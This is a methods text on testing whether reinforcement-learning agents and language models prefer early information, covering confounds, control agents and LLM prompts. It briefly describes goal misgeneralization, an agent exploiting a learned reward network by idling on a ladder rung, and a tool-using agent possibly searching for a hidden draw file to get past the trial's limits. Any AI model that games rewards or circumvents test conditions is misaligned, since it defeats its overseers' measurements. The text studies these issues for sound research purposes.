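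Value estimates help to explain an agent's choices but can't substitute for observing them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with one component for choosing actions and another for estimating value. In a game where the agent had to reach a coin, the two components learned to track different things. A tester who inferred a timing preference from such an agent's value estimates could be wrong about what it would choose.

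### Agents with a known answer

The negative control is a plain reward maximiser trained on the basic trial. The positive controls are agents with a preference the tester built in, so the test should recover the size of that preference as well as its direction.

| Control agent | Timing premium the test should find |
|---|---|
| Plain reward maximiser | 0% |
| Reward maximiser that can sell its claim for 8 points | 29% |
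| Gains 0.1 points for each step on which it knows the result before payment | 9% |
| Loses 0.1 points for each such step | −9% |
| Recursive utility, with a reward at every step of the wait | 14.7% |

The second figure assumes that the price cuts every reward, including the 8 points from a sale, so the early option is worth 14 points before the cut and 10 after. The agent with a negative premium is worth including because, without it, a fault in the late-side prices would go unnoticed.

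In the third row, the agent gets a reward for information itself. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a similar interpretation of animals' choices, in which information itself acts as a reward. They cite evidence that, in people and macaques, the dopamine neurons that respond to rewards such as food and water also encode the value of information.

The tester has to choose carefully when the agent gets this bonus. A single point for learning the result would not create a timing preference, because the agent would earn the same point at step ten under the late option. But if γ were 0.95, the point would be worth 0.95 at step one and 0.60 at step ten. The agent would then give up about 6 per cent for early news, because discounting makes an earlier bonus worth more. Giving the agent 0.1 points for each step at which it knows the result avoids this problem.

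The recursive-utility agent has Epstein-Zin preferences. The 14.7 per cent figure comes from the earlier example with a paid wait. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes that lifetime value under these preferences has no neat formula as a sum, so one has to work with the recursion directly, as in that example.

Training an agent to have these preferences is harder than calculating them, because the usual shortcut of updating from one observed next state at a time removes the timing preference. The recursion contains the term (E[V′^a])^(r/a), so the agent has to average V′^a over the possible next states before it applies the outer power. If the agent stores V^r and updates it from a single next state, the term becomes (V′^a)^(r/a), which equals V′^r. The exponent a disappears, so the agent's attitude to risk no longer differs from its attitude to uneven rewards. In the earlier three-date example,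 this agent would value both options at 4.00 points instead of 3.65 and 3.37.

In a small trial the tester can fix this by keeping a separate running average of V′^a for each screen and option, and applying the power afterwards. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (Peng and Guo, 2026) does something similar for large problems by training a separate neural network to estimate the certainty equivalent. Peng and Guo checked their method against exact solutions where these existed, and for most problems its errors on new data were between 0.0001 and 0.001. Errors this small would not hide a premium of 14.7 per cent.

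An agent that merely dislikes risk may not work as a positive control. Stanca gives a local measure of how strongly an agent prefers early news:

−φ″(x)/φ′(x) + b φ″(bx + y)/φ′(bx + y)

Here φ and b are the risk function and discount factor in his recursion, x is a future value and y is the utility the agent gets before it. For the exponential function φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), a common choice for risk-sensitive agents, the measure is (1 − b)/θ. Without discounting (b = 1), the measure is zero, so the agent is indifferent to timing however much it dislikes risk. A tester who used this undiscounted agent as a positive control would wrongly conclude that the test had failed.

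### Cues the agent has seen less often

Many training methods encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. This *novelty bonus* can favour the early option if the tester uses two informative cues but only one uninformative cue. After 100 trials of each option, the agent has seen the uninformative cue 100 times and each informative cue about 50 times. If the bonus for a cue is 1/√N points, where N is the number of times the agent has seen it, the agent gets 0.10 points for the uninformative cue and about 0.14 for an informative one.

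After 10,000 trials of each option, the gap is only 0.004 points, but that is enough to break a tie. Switching off the bonus during the test doesn't help, because the agent's value estimates already include the bonuses from training. The remedy is to use two uninformative cues that appear as often as the informative ones, and to train some agents without the bonus.

Some programs encourage exploration by giving new options a high starting value instead. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* fitted such a model to people choosing between pictures. On average, participants behaved as if an untried picture was worth 41 pence if it was novel and 37 pence if it was familiar. In an agent, high starting values can have a much larger effect if training stops too soon.

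Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 20 points for every cue, has a learning rate of 0.1 and updates each cue's estimate from the final payment. After 20 trials of each option, it has seen the single uninformative cue 20 times, and the estimate for that cue has fallen to about 11.2 points on average. It has seen each informative cue only about ten times. The estimate for the winning cue is still 20, which is correct, and the estimate for the losing cue has fallen to 7.0, so the early option looks worth about 13.5 points. The agent would seem willing to give up over 2 points to learn the result early. If all the estimates had started at zero, the agent would seem willing to give up the same amount to learn the result late.

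With two uninformative cues, each also seen ten times, the late option would also look worth 13.5 points on average, and the bias would disappear. This works only because the odds are even. If the agent wins 90 per cent of the time, it sees the winning cue much more often than either of two equally common uninformative cues, so it corrects its estimate of the winning cue sooner. In Beierholm and Dayan's simulations, the animal at first chose the informative option too often when starting values were low and the chance of reward was high, and too rarely when starting values were high and the chance was low.

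The uninformative cues should appear in the same proportions as the informative ones, whatever the odds of each outcome. The tester can train the same agent from starting values that are too low, accurate and too high, and save copies at several points in training. If the preference depends on the starting values, or shrinks steadily from one copy to the next, the agent hasn't finished learning.

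Equal frequencies may be impossible in a more complex environment, and the tester would then have to estimate the effect of novelty. *Distinct motivations to seek out information in healthy individuals and problem gamblers* used a model with separate terms for novelty and for information in general. This model explained the choices of both healthy participants and problem gamblers better than one that combined the two terms. It suggested that the healthy participants had a stronger preference for novelty, while the gamblers had a stronger preference for information in general. A combined term would have hidden this difference. In a timing test, it could also make a preference for new cues look like a preference for early information.

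### What the agent forgets during the wait

An agent without memory bases its estimates on the current screen alone. Suppose the late option shows a blank screen during the wait, and the agent sees the same blank screen just as often in practice trials that give no points. It can't tell the two situations apart, so its estimate for the blank screen settles at 5 points, halfway between 10 and zero. The early option leads to signals that the agent correctly values at 20 and zero, or 10 on average. The agent therefore prefers the early option, even if that option's points are cut by up to 50 per cent, although it gets no reward for information.

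Showing the step number, the chosen option and the signal on every screen prevents this mistake, because the agent doesn't have to remember anything. A tester who wants to study agents with memory can then remove these details one at a time and see whether a preference appears.

Poor memory can also hide a preference. If the signal appears only at step one and the agent has forgotten it by step two, the early option hardly differs from the late one. To check, the tester can train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the result from the agent's internal state at step nine. If the probe does no better than chance, the agent probably hasn't retained the result. Rewarding the agent for reporting the result instead would be a mistake, because that would make the early signal useful.

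Beierholm and Dayan describe a subtler memory problem. A standard learning model gives the monkeys in their example no reason to prefer the informative target, but it assumes that the animal keeps track of where it is in the trial until the water arrives. They suggest that an animal is more likely to stop keeping track when it expects little reward, and that it then learns too low a value for the cue it saw. They call this effect Pavlovian because the animal's expectation of reward triggers it automatically, whether or not it helps the animal.

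Suppose that the agent in the basic trial never loses track after a winning cue, but does so 10 per cent of the time after an uninformative cue and 40 per cent of the time after a losing cue. When it loses track, it treats the cue as worth nothing. The winning cue keeps its full value of 20 points, and the losing cue is worth nothing anyway. Only the uninformative cues lose value, from 10 points to 9, so the agent would give up to 10 per cent of its reward for the early option.

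With suitable settings, Beierholm and Dayan's model reproduced the gradual growth of the preference in both monkeys and the activity of their dopamine neurons. It also reproduced how slowly the monkeys changed their choices after the experimenters swapped the targets' colours. Learning or reversing the preference took between 1,200 and 2,400 free choices. The model explains these results without a reward for information, but it doesn't rule one out. Beierholm and Dayan point out that any account will produce the preference if it makes two certain cues worth more, on average, than one uncertain cue. Growing distress during an uncertain wait would have the same effect.

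The tester can look for these lapses directly in an artificial agent. If the agent's estimate under the late option drifts from 10 points towards zero in some trials before the payment arrives, the agent is losing track of the payment. Keeping all the relevant details on the screen should then remove its preference for learning early, while an agent with a real bonus for information would still prefer to learn early.

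The tester can also remove the good-news cue by showing a signal after a loss and leaving the screen blank after a win, with a different screen for the late option. The agent still learns the result at step one, so a bonus for information should have the same effect as before. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* reviews several explanations, including Beierholm and Dayan's, in which animals prefer the informative option because the good-news cue becomes rewarding in itself. These explanations predict that the preference can develop only if the animal can perceive such a cue.

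The way a tester builds the reward can also make a cue rewarding. Some agents get their reward from a second network trained to score how well they are doing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses such an agent in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a ladder to reach a key. The second network gave reward for states from which success seemed likely, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In the timing trial, a network that gave 1 point for the winning cue and nothing for the other screens would make the early option worth an extra half point. The tester should calculate the reward with a fixed rule or check what the second network gives for each cue.

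### A learner that reacts more to good surprises

The learning rule itself can make an agent prefer to receive news gradually. *A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making* uses a rule that multiplies positive prediction errors by 1 + k and negative ones by 1 − k. With k = 1/3, a positive error changes the agent's estimate twice as much as a negative error of the same size.

Take a lottery that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The agent's estimate v stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward changes cancel out:

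2p(1 − v) = (1 − p)v, which gives v = 2p/(1 + p)

With a 50% chance of winning, v is 0.667, so the agent overvalues the lottery, but by the same amount whether it learns the result early or late. If the result comes at step one, the first screen leads to a value of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the agent's estimate for that screen settles at 0.667. If the result comes at step ten, the estimate for the screen just before the result settles at 0.667. Each earlier screen always leads to a screen with that value, so its estimate settles at 0.667 too.

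Now suppose that a first cue moves the odds to 0.75 or 0.25 and the full result follows later. The same formula gives values of 0.857 and 0.4 after the two cues. Before the cue, the agent has an equal chance of moving to either value, so its estimate settles where

2(0.857 − v) = v − 0.4

This gives v ≈ 0.705. The agent would give up about 5.4 per cent of its reward to receive the news in two parts, because there are now two occasions on which it overreacts to good news. A learner that reacts twice as strongly to bad surprises has the opposite preference:

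| How the result arrives | Stronger reaction to good surprises | Stronger reaction to bad surprises |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, early | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| All at once, late | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| In two parts | 0.705 | 0.295 |

For a prize of 20 points, the last column gives 6.67 and 5.90, the same values as for the disappointment-averse agent in an earlier section. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) explains the match by proving that this kind of asymmetric learning converges to the value in Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, provided that the rewards are bounded and independent and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The proof covers repeated draws of a single reward. For problems with several steps, the paper cites a 2022 result by Beggs, in which reference-dependent learning converges to a recursive utility of the Epstein-Zin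 type.

The two-part result also depends on updating one step at a time. If the agent instead updated its estimate of the value at the moment of choice directly from the final payment, it would learn from a 50% chance of receiving 1 regardless of how the news arrived, and would value all three versions at 0.667. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, make a related distinction for agents that judge a gamble by the average of its worst outcomes, between applying this measure once to the whole distribution of outcomes and applying it again at every step. In one of their examples, an agent that considers the worst tenth of outcomes at every step accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

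Risk-sensitive agents often learn asymmetrically by design. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) derives a family of such agents by passing each prediction error through a utility function, and proves that one of them converges. In *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk*, asymmetric updating also explained people's choices better than every other learning model tested.

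It is safer to read the asymmetry between learning from good and bad surprises from the agent's program than to estimate it from choices, because the estimate can depend on what initial expectations are assumed. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* found no significant asymmetry when its model gave every participant the same initial expectation. When the model allowed these expectations to vary, the paper found that people learned more from bad surprises.

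To test whether the learning rule's asymmetry explains an agent's preference for gradual news, the tester can retrain the agent with k = 0 and, separately, with updates from the final payment. If the asymmetry is the cause, the preference should disappear in both cases. Offering a choice between a single early signal and a single late one avoids the problem.

### An agent that seeks positive surprises

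The agents so far want reward and react to prediction errors only in order to learn. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that seeks positive prediction errors for their own sake. It maximises the expected sum of its future prediction errors, with later ones discounted:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Each δ adds the discounted estimate for the next state and subtracts the estimate for the current one. When we add them up, every estimate except the first cancels out, leaving

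U = V − V̂

where V is the true expected reward from the starting state and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. The calculation treats V̂ as fixed, or at least as changing slowly. Gershman also describes a mixed agent that maximises αV + (1 − α)U, which becomes an ordinary reward maximiser when α is 1.

Gershman predicts that this agent will seek information when its estimates are too low, because the news is then better than expected on average, and avoid information when they are too high. As an example of seeking, he cites pigeons that preferred a 50 per cent chance of food to guaranteed food, but only when coloured lights signalled in advance whether the food was coming. He suggests that the delay between light and food made the pigeons' estimates noisy and too low. He connects avoidance with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic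 testing.

This work proposes a framework and matches it to existing findings, but doesn't test it on trained agents. Gershman says the framework isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

The formula also needs an extra assumption to predict a preference in the basic trial. V is the same for both options, so if V̂ is also the same, U is too and the agent is indifferent. One could assume that the agent underestimates one option more than the other. Gershman also suggests thinking of the agent as discounting prediction errors instead of rewards, so that it prefers good surprises sooner and bad ones later.

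Suppose that rewards aren't discounted, that each prediction error counts for 5 per cent less with every step, and that the agent values the lottery at 8 points before any news. The result is then on average 2 points better than the agent expected. This surprise is worth 1.9 points at step one and 1.2 at step ten, so the agent prefers to learn the result early. If the agent values the lottery at 12 points, the result is on average 2 points worse than expected, and the agent prefers to learn it late.

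A tester could build this agent with two sets of estimates. Training the first set on a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of winning would give a value of 8 points before any news, and a 60 per cent chance would give 12. The tester would then freeze this set as V̂, train the second set at the true odds of 50 per cent as V, and let the agent choose. Changing the odds works better than changing the prize. If the first set were trained with a prize of 16 points instead, the agent would also undervalue the winning cue, and most of the good surprise would come only at the payment under either option.

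### Does the preference come from earlier training?

An agent may choose to learn an outcome early, even when the knowledge is useless, because early knowledge was useful during training. The tester checks this by training two groups of agents that differ only in whether they can use early knowledge during training.

1. **Pair the agents.** Start one agent in each group from the same network and the same random seed.
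2. **Train.** In the first group, let the agents sell their claim for 8 points at step five, after the early signal. In the second group, offer the same sale before the agent chooses between early and late news, so that the signal comes too late to help. Add 4 points to every trial in the second group, so that well-trained agents in both groups average 14.
3. **Balance the cues.** Use forced trials so that both groups see every signal equally often.
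4. **Freeze and test.** Remove the sale for both groups, and offer the useless trial at each price.
5. **Compare.** Subtract the premium of the second agent in each pair from that of the first.

If only the first group gives up reward to learn outcomes early, the cause is its training history. If both groups give up about the same amount, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a novelty bonus or a memory problem.

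No published study appears to have run this experiment on the timing of news, but Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect in agents that collected keys they didn't need. The agents could collect keys in a maze and use them to open chests, and only the chests gave reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys had no use and collecting them delayed the reward. The agents had not seen the test mazes in training, and the pattern was consistent across random seeds.

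Early news in the first group plays the same role as a key, although collecting a key is a step towards a goal, while news changes only what the agent knows. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary reward training can leave an agent pursuing something that is no longer useful.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the keys and chests and sorts mazes by whether they can reveal this kind of mistake. In many layouts, an agent that wants keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants only chests. Mazes with ten keys and three chests usually separate them, because the first agent makes long detours for keys it doesn't need. Similarly, if learning an outcome early doesn't reduce an agent's reward, a reward maximiser may choose it just as an agent that prefers early knowledge would. Deducting some reward for learning early helps separate these two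 agents, as the detours do in the mazes.

The agent also needs a way to know that the news has become useless. If the choice screen looks the same in the test as in training, an agent from the first group has good reason to expect another chance to sell, and its choice shows only that it learned its task. The tester can add a marker to the choice screen to show whether a sale will be possible. Some of the first group's training trials should have the "no sale" marker and no sale, so that the agent can learn what the marker means.

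Including even a few no-sale trials in training might make a large difference. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agents learned to run to the end and often ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because agents that ignored the coin in those levels lost reward. Without a penalty for choosing early news, a no-sale trial gives the agent no reason to change its habit, so at least some of the no-sale trials in training should include one. The tester could train separate groups of agents with no-sale trials making up 0, 2, 10 and 50 per cent of the total, and see how quickly the premium falls.

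*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) provides related evidence from language-model agents. In one example, an agent could spend points to inspect up to 14 candidates before choosing one. The original model found the best candidate early but inspected all 14, spending 134 points and finishing with −40.71. After training on similar tasks, the model stopped after eight inspections, spent 27 points, chose the same candidate and finished with 66.29. The later inspections could have revealed a better candidate, so the information wasn't useless by design, but the example suggests that training can change how much information an agent buys.

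In the final stage of the experiment, the tester unfreezes copies of the agents and lets them continue learning on the useless trial, with the early option giving 5 per cent less reward. An agent that chooses early news only because it used to help should gradually stop, since each such choice now loses reward. The control agent that gains 0.1 points per informed step should never stop, because its bonus is worth 9 per cent, more than the 5 per cent it loses. The tester should allow plenty of time, as the slow reversals in the monkeys show, and include the control agents to see how long unlearning normally takes. A later section considers whether such a habit should count as an intrinsic preference.

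## Testing language models

A language model can read the rules of a trial and choose in its first reply, so the tester doesn't have to train it on the task. But its choice is harder to interpret than a reinforcement-learning agent's. The tester didn't write the model's reward, can't assume that points affect its choices, and has to decide what "early" means for a system that computes nothing between messages.

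### A sample prompt

The prompt below uses the lottery with a reward at every step, because Epstein-Zin preferences can't show up when there are no rewards during the wait. Here, choosing the early option reduces all rewards by 5 per cent.

> This is the only round of a game for points. The round has ten steps, and you get one message at each step.
>
> A computer has already drawn HIGH or LOW, with equal chance. You receive 4 points at each of steps 1 to 9. At step 10 you receive 9 points if the draw was HIGH and 1 point if it was LOW. The points go on your score, and nobody can use them for anything else. Nothing you write can change the draw, the points or the length of the round.
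>
> K: At step 1 you see a circle if the draw was HIGH and a square if it was LOW. You receive 5% fewer points at every step. The average total is 38.95 points.
>
> M: At step 1 you see a triangle or a star, picked at random and unrelated to the draw. You receive the points stated above. The average total is 41 points.
>
> Under both options you see the draw at step 10. Reply with K or M only. After that, reply "next" to each message.

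A program then runs the round. It sends the model the shape at step one, awards the points at each step, and continues regardless of what the model writes.

The prompt contains no instruction to maximise points, because following it would hide any preference the model has for early news. The tester can add that instruction in a separate set of trials. If the model gives up 5 per cent of its points without the instruction and none with it, it can evidently work out which option is worth more.

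The average totals are included because models can be bad at calculating them. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in seven open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. All seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 per cent of the time. But when the prompt gave two chances of success and a score deduction, they picked the action with the higher expected score only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of the time, on a task where always giving the same answer would be right 50 per cent of the time. Stating both expected scores raised the models' rate to between 83.4 and 99.7 per cent.

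If the tester can see the model's token probabilities, one reply gives more than a yes or no. You and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the best alternative from that of the choice they were studying. They treated a measurement as valid only if the permitted replies had at least half of the total probability. In the timing test the equivalent is

m = log P(early) − log P(late)

Suppose m is 0.7 when the prompt lists the early option first and −0.3 when it lists it second. The average, 0.2, is the model's preference for learning early, and half the difference, 0.5, is the effect of being listed first. At a temperature of 1, a preference of 0.2 means the model would choose the early option about 55 per cent of the time if position had no effect. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, or it reasons at length before it answers, the tester has to repeat the prompt and count the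 choices.

### Described odds or observed results

The sample prompt gives the model the odds. A tester could instead show the model a record of past draws and let it infer the odds, which is closer to how animals and reinforcement-learning agents learn about a lottery.

A model's choices can depend on the format in which the options are presented. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models on risky choices and found that conversational models chose differently when the same prospects appeared as a description and as a list of past outcomes (summarised in Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*). The experiment concerned which gamble to take, not when to learn its result, but it is a good reason to run the timing test in both formats.

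Describing the odds to the model avoids two problems that come with showing it a record of past draws. First, if each option has its own record of eight fair draws, the two records will show different numbers of wins about 80 per cent of the time, and the model may pick the option that seems luckier. The tester should show one record for the lottery, since both options concern the same draw. Second, a record leaves the model unsure of the odds, so an early result could help it in a later round. After four wins in eight draws, someone who began with no idea of the odds should estimate the chance of winning at 50 per cent, give or take about 15 percentage points. The tester should therefore start with described odds, and use only a single round in any version with a record.

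### Making the points count

Points in a prompt are hypothetical unless something keeps score. A tester can keep a real score by putting the lottery inside a longer task. The model first answers 20 questions for points, then plays the lottery, and a program adds both results to one total. The questions should come before the lottery because, if they came during the wait, a model that had seen a bad result might try harder or give up, and the early news would affect its score.

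A pass mark causes the same problem. If the model needs 60 points to pass and still has work to do, it can use the result of the draw to determine how much of that work is necessary.

Even a real point total may not influence the model. The tester can check by offering it 2 points to copy out a long passage in some conversations and nothing for the same work in others. If the model accepts equally often in both cases, it isn't responding to the points, and its choices about how many points to give up for early news are weak evidence of how much it values that news.

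The lottery could also award tool calls, which have a more obvious use than points. The model might win either one or nine extra searches for a task that begins after step ten. Knowing the number early would help the model plan that task, so the tester should keep the task secret until the wait is over. Early knowledge may still be of some use, since a model with hidden reasoning can make general plans without knowing the task. This version is therefore better for checking the result from plain points than for replacing it.

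### One reply or a full episode

The shortest test stops after the model answers K or M, which gives only a stated preference. Playing out the round means the choice takes effect, but it requires nine more short replies.

In a one-round test, the model chooses without any experience of the options, because each new conversation starts from the same text. The tester can start the conversation with four forced rounds, with one high and one low result under each option, so that the model sees how both options work and neither looks luckier. The prompt must then say that there are five rounds and that each draw is independent.

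An agent with tools can advance the round by calling a function instead of writing "next". This resembles how people use such agents, but it gives the agent more ways to interfere with the trial, such as looking for the file that contains the draw. The tester should store the draw on a separate machine, give the agent only the function that advances the round, and log every call. If an agent chooses the late option and then searches for the result, the tester should report that separately. The search may indicate an interest in the result, but it also means that the late option no longer guaranteed a delay.

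### What "early" means without a wait

A person who learns a result nine days before payment lives through those nine days, but a language model computes only while it reads a message and writes a reply. Whether the program sends the next message after a second or a week, the model receives the same text and computes the same scores, so the delay itself can't affect its choice unless the text includes the time.

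Delay could still mean any of the following:

- **Order of messages.** The result appears before the payment or together with it. In the smallest version, a single message contains both, and the options differ only in which sentence comes first.
- **Intervening steps.** The model writes some number of replies with the result in its context, which is the text it can read while it writes. In the sample prompt, it writes nine such replies before payment under the early option and none under the late one.
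- **Stated dates.** The prompt says that the model will see the draw today or in 30 days, and that payment comes in 30 days. The messages themselves may follow each other at once.

The tester can vary the number of steps and the dates in the prompt independently. The table shows how much reward two hypothetical models would give up to learn the result early. For one model, each reply it writes without knowing the result is as bad as losing 1 per cent of its reward. The other model responds only to the dates.

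| Stated wait | Replies between early news and payment | Premium if steps matter | Premium if dates matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| None | 9 | 9% | 0% |
| 30 days | 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 30 days | 9 | 9% | 6% |

A model that follows the second pattern may be reproducing what people write about waiting. The 30 days never pass, so its premium measures a response to a described delay. A premium that grows with the number of replies is closer to the preference in the basic trial, because the timing of the news actually changes how much processing the model does with and without it.

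Telling a model how long it will wait can have odd effects. You et al. let models either answer a question alone or ask an expert. In one set of trials, models lost no points for asking. Telling them that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate of asking in five of the seven models, by between 0.7 and 23.0 percentage points. Extending the wait to 10 seconds lowered the rate by 8.1 points in one model and by less than 2 in two others. So mentioning a wait, even one of 0 seconds, could matter more than making it longer. In another task, which described delays as the state of a server, the model Phi-4-mini-instruct asked 68.6 per cent of the time at first, 29.7 per cent when the delay reached 20 seconds and 70.8 per cent at 150 seconds.

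A tester who compared only one short wait with one long one could draw almost any conclusion from a curve like that. The tester should try at least four or five wait lengths, and both options should mention time in the same words.

Forgetting is less of a problem than for reinforcement-learning agents, because the shape from step one stays in the conversation. But some agent software shortens old messages to save space, so the tester should save the exact text the model received at each step and check that the shape was still there.

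### Running the test

1. **Fix the model.** Record the exact version that answered, since a provider can change the model behind a name. Chandramouli and Gernand requested OpenAI's models by their general names and logged the dated version that replied.
2. **Check understanding.** In separate conversations, ask the earlier questions about each option's payoffs, and also ask when the draw appears.
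3. **Check the price.** Offer the pair of differently priced late options described earlier. If the model doesn't reliably take the cheaper one, the price ladder won't work.
4. **Run the ladder.** Apply the six cuts suggested earlier, from 0 to 90 per cent, to one option at a time. That makes 11 price conditions. With both orders and both assignments of the letters, there are 44 prompts. Running each 25 times takes 1,100 conversations of ten replies each.
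5. **Start afresh.** Use a new conversation for every round, turn off any memory that carries over between conversations, and vary which shapes predict the draw.
6. **Change the meaning of delay.** Repeat the ladder with different numbers of steps and different stated dates.
7. **Add a use for the news.** Repeat it with an offer that makes early news valuable, as described at the end of this section.

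### Models that pay for help at a guaranteed loss

Several recent studies let models pay for information or decide how much to read. None offers the result of a fixed lottery either early or late, so they can't measure a timing premium. They do indicate which parts of the protocol are most likely to fail.

The main experiment by You and colleagues is relevant to the price ladder. Seven models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions, which they could answer alone or by asking an expert. A correct answer from either the model or the expert earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The experimenters varied the expert's stated accuracy, a fixed fee for asking and a further charge for waiting, in 54 combinations. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert ended with at most −0.5 points even if the answer was correct, whereas a model that answered alone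 could not score below zero.

All seven models still asked, at rates from 20.8 to 94.1 per cent when averaged over the nine combinations with that charge. Six asked more often at the highest charge than when waiting was free. In four models, introducing the first charge, 0.1 points, raised the rate by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

These choices weren't random, since every model asked more often when it was less confident of its own answer. But the models hardly asked more often when the expert was better, as they should have if they had cared about being right and not about points. With no charges, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent changed the rate of asking by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. A model that maximised its expected score would have raised its rate by 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points.

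If a price ladder charged only for early news, a model like this could seem to have an enormous timing premium. You et al. also moved the charge from asking to answering alone, and a timing test should likewise price both options. In six models, moving the charge changed the response to it less than it should have.

The seven models are fairly small, and You and colleagues turned off their reasoning mode. They also selected models that asked between 5 and 95 per cent of the time when an 80 per cent accurate expert was free. A wider experiment covered 46 models from nine developers. At the highest charge, 16 of them asked more than half of the time and 28 asked more than 5 per cent of the time, judging by the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The problem is common but not universal, so each model needs its own price check.

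Fine-tuning three models on similar choices cut the points they lost through bad decisions by 59 to 87 per cent, but the models then became less consistent across conditions in which asking had the same expected score. A tester who fine-tuned a model to respond to prices before the timing test would have to check for this inconsistency, and would be measuring the trained model instead of the original.

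### Looking up the answer to a puzzle

In *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), models could buy information after finishing a task. A model saw a nine-letter word with two or four letters missing and tried to complete it for a bonus. If the guess was wrong, the experimenters didn't say so, but asked whether the model needed to check the correct answer. Each of the 60 words appeared ten times. Models checked the answer in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, while people in an earlier experiment did so in 37.8 per cent.

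According to the prompt, the model would lose part of its bonus if it looked, but the prompt didn't specify how much. The version published the following year, *Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), states in its main text that looking doesn't affect any reward, but its appendix and prompt still include the deduction. That version also no longer gives the percentages in its text. Without knowing the size of the deduction, nobody can convert the choices into a share of reward.

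The answer came too late to improve the guess on that word. It could help later only if the words shared a conversation, and neither version reports whether they did. In a shared conversation, an answer could help directly when the same word came up again, and a model could also learn how often its guesses were wrong.

Even then, the wording makes the choice hard to interpret. The prompt included a warning that the model's guess might be wrong, and the firmest way to decline was to reply "No need, I know the answer". No reply suited a model that was unsure of its guess but did not prefer to learn the answer. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human figure comes from published results rather than a matched experiment.

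The game measures curiosity about an answer. The correct word also reveals whether the guess earned the bonus, so interest in the reward may partly explain a model's choice to see it. But a model that declined was not promised the answer later, so the game has the same limitation as the experiment with the heated probe, in that it compares knowing with not knowing. The 2026 version concludes that such behaviour doesn't reflect an intrinsic trait of curiosity, partly because answers to a curiosity questionnaire changed a great deal with the role that the prompt assigned.

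A tester could turn the game into a timing test by separating the word from the reward. The model guesses the word, but a fair draw unrelated to the guess determines its bonus. The model then chooses whether to see the missing word or the result of the draw at step one, and it sees the other at step ten. It should choose the word if it mainly prefers to learn answers, and the draw if it has a special preference for learning about its own uncertain reward.

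### How much models read when reading is free

Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models a choice between a safe and a risky option, such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards with details about the options, such as their costs and worst cases. The cards were free, but the limit was set at zero, two, three or four. The analysis covers 11,519 choices.

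The models nearly always opened as many cards as they could. With a limit of four, each model's average was between 3.98 and 4.00. The 198 students in the human part of the study were more selective, opening all four cards in 54 per cent of decisions about gains and 34 per cent of decisions about losses. The loss scenarios always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between gains and losses.

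The comparison does not show that the models had a stronger preference for information than the students, because a card could inform the choice that followed and the two groups followed different procedures. Models had to name all their cards before reading any, while students opened them one at a time and could stop. If a model named no card, the program asked again, but students were free to open none. The timing test should accept a model's first refusal.

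The study mainly examined the effect of wording. Without cards, models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt described losses instead of gains. With a limit of two cards, this gap was smaller in every model, but in two models it grew again as the limit rose to four. The change in prompt format may explain part of the initial decrease, and most of the added details counted against the risky option. A timing test should therefore describe the lottery in the same terms under both options and treat gains and losses as separate experiments.

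The same materials could test interest in useless information if the model had to commit to the safe or the risky option before deciding how many cards to open, at a stated price per card, so the cards couldn't inform that choice. This would still measure interest in facts about the options, so it couldn't replace a test in which the model chooses when to see the outcome.

### Comparing trials with and without a later choice

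*CogBench* (2024) adapts human psychology experiments to language models. One of them, the "horizon task", varies whether information has a later use. The model chooses between two options whose rewards follow fixed distributions. It makes four forced choices, then either one free choice or six. In some games, three of the forced choices are for one option and one is for the other.

A model with six choices left can try the less familiar option and use what it learns in the remaining five, but a model with one choice left can't use the information. Suppose a model picks the less familiar option in 75 per cent of games with six choices left and 60 per cent of games with one. The 15-point difference is its response to the usefulness of information. Usefulness can't explain the 60 per cent, but a liking for novelty or risk could, since the less familiar option is also more uncertain. The task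 doesn't measure a preference for learning outcomes early, because the model can't get the information without taking that option's reward.

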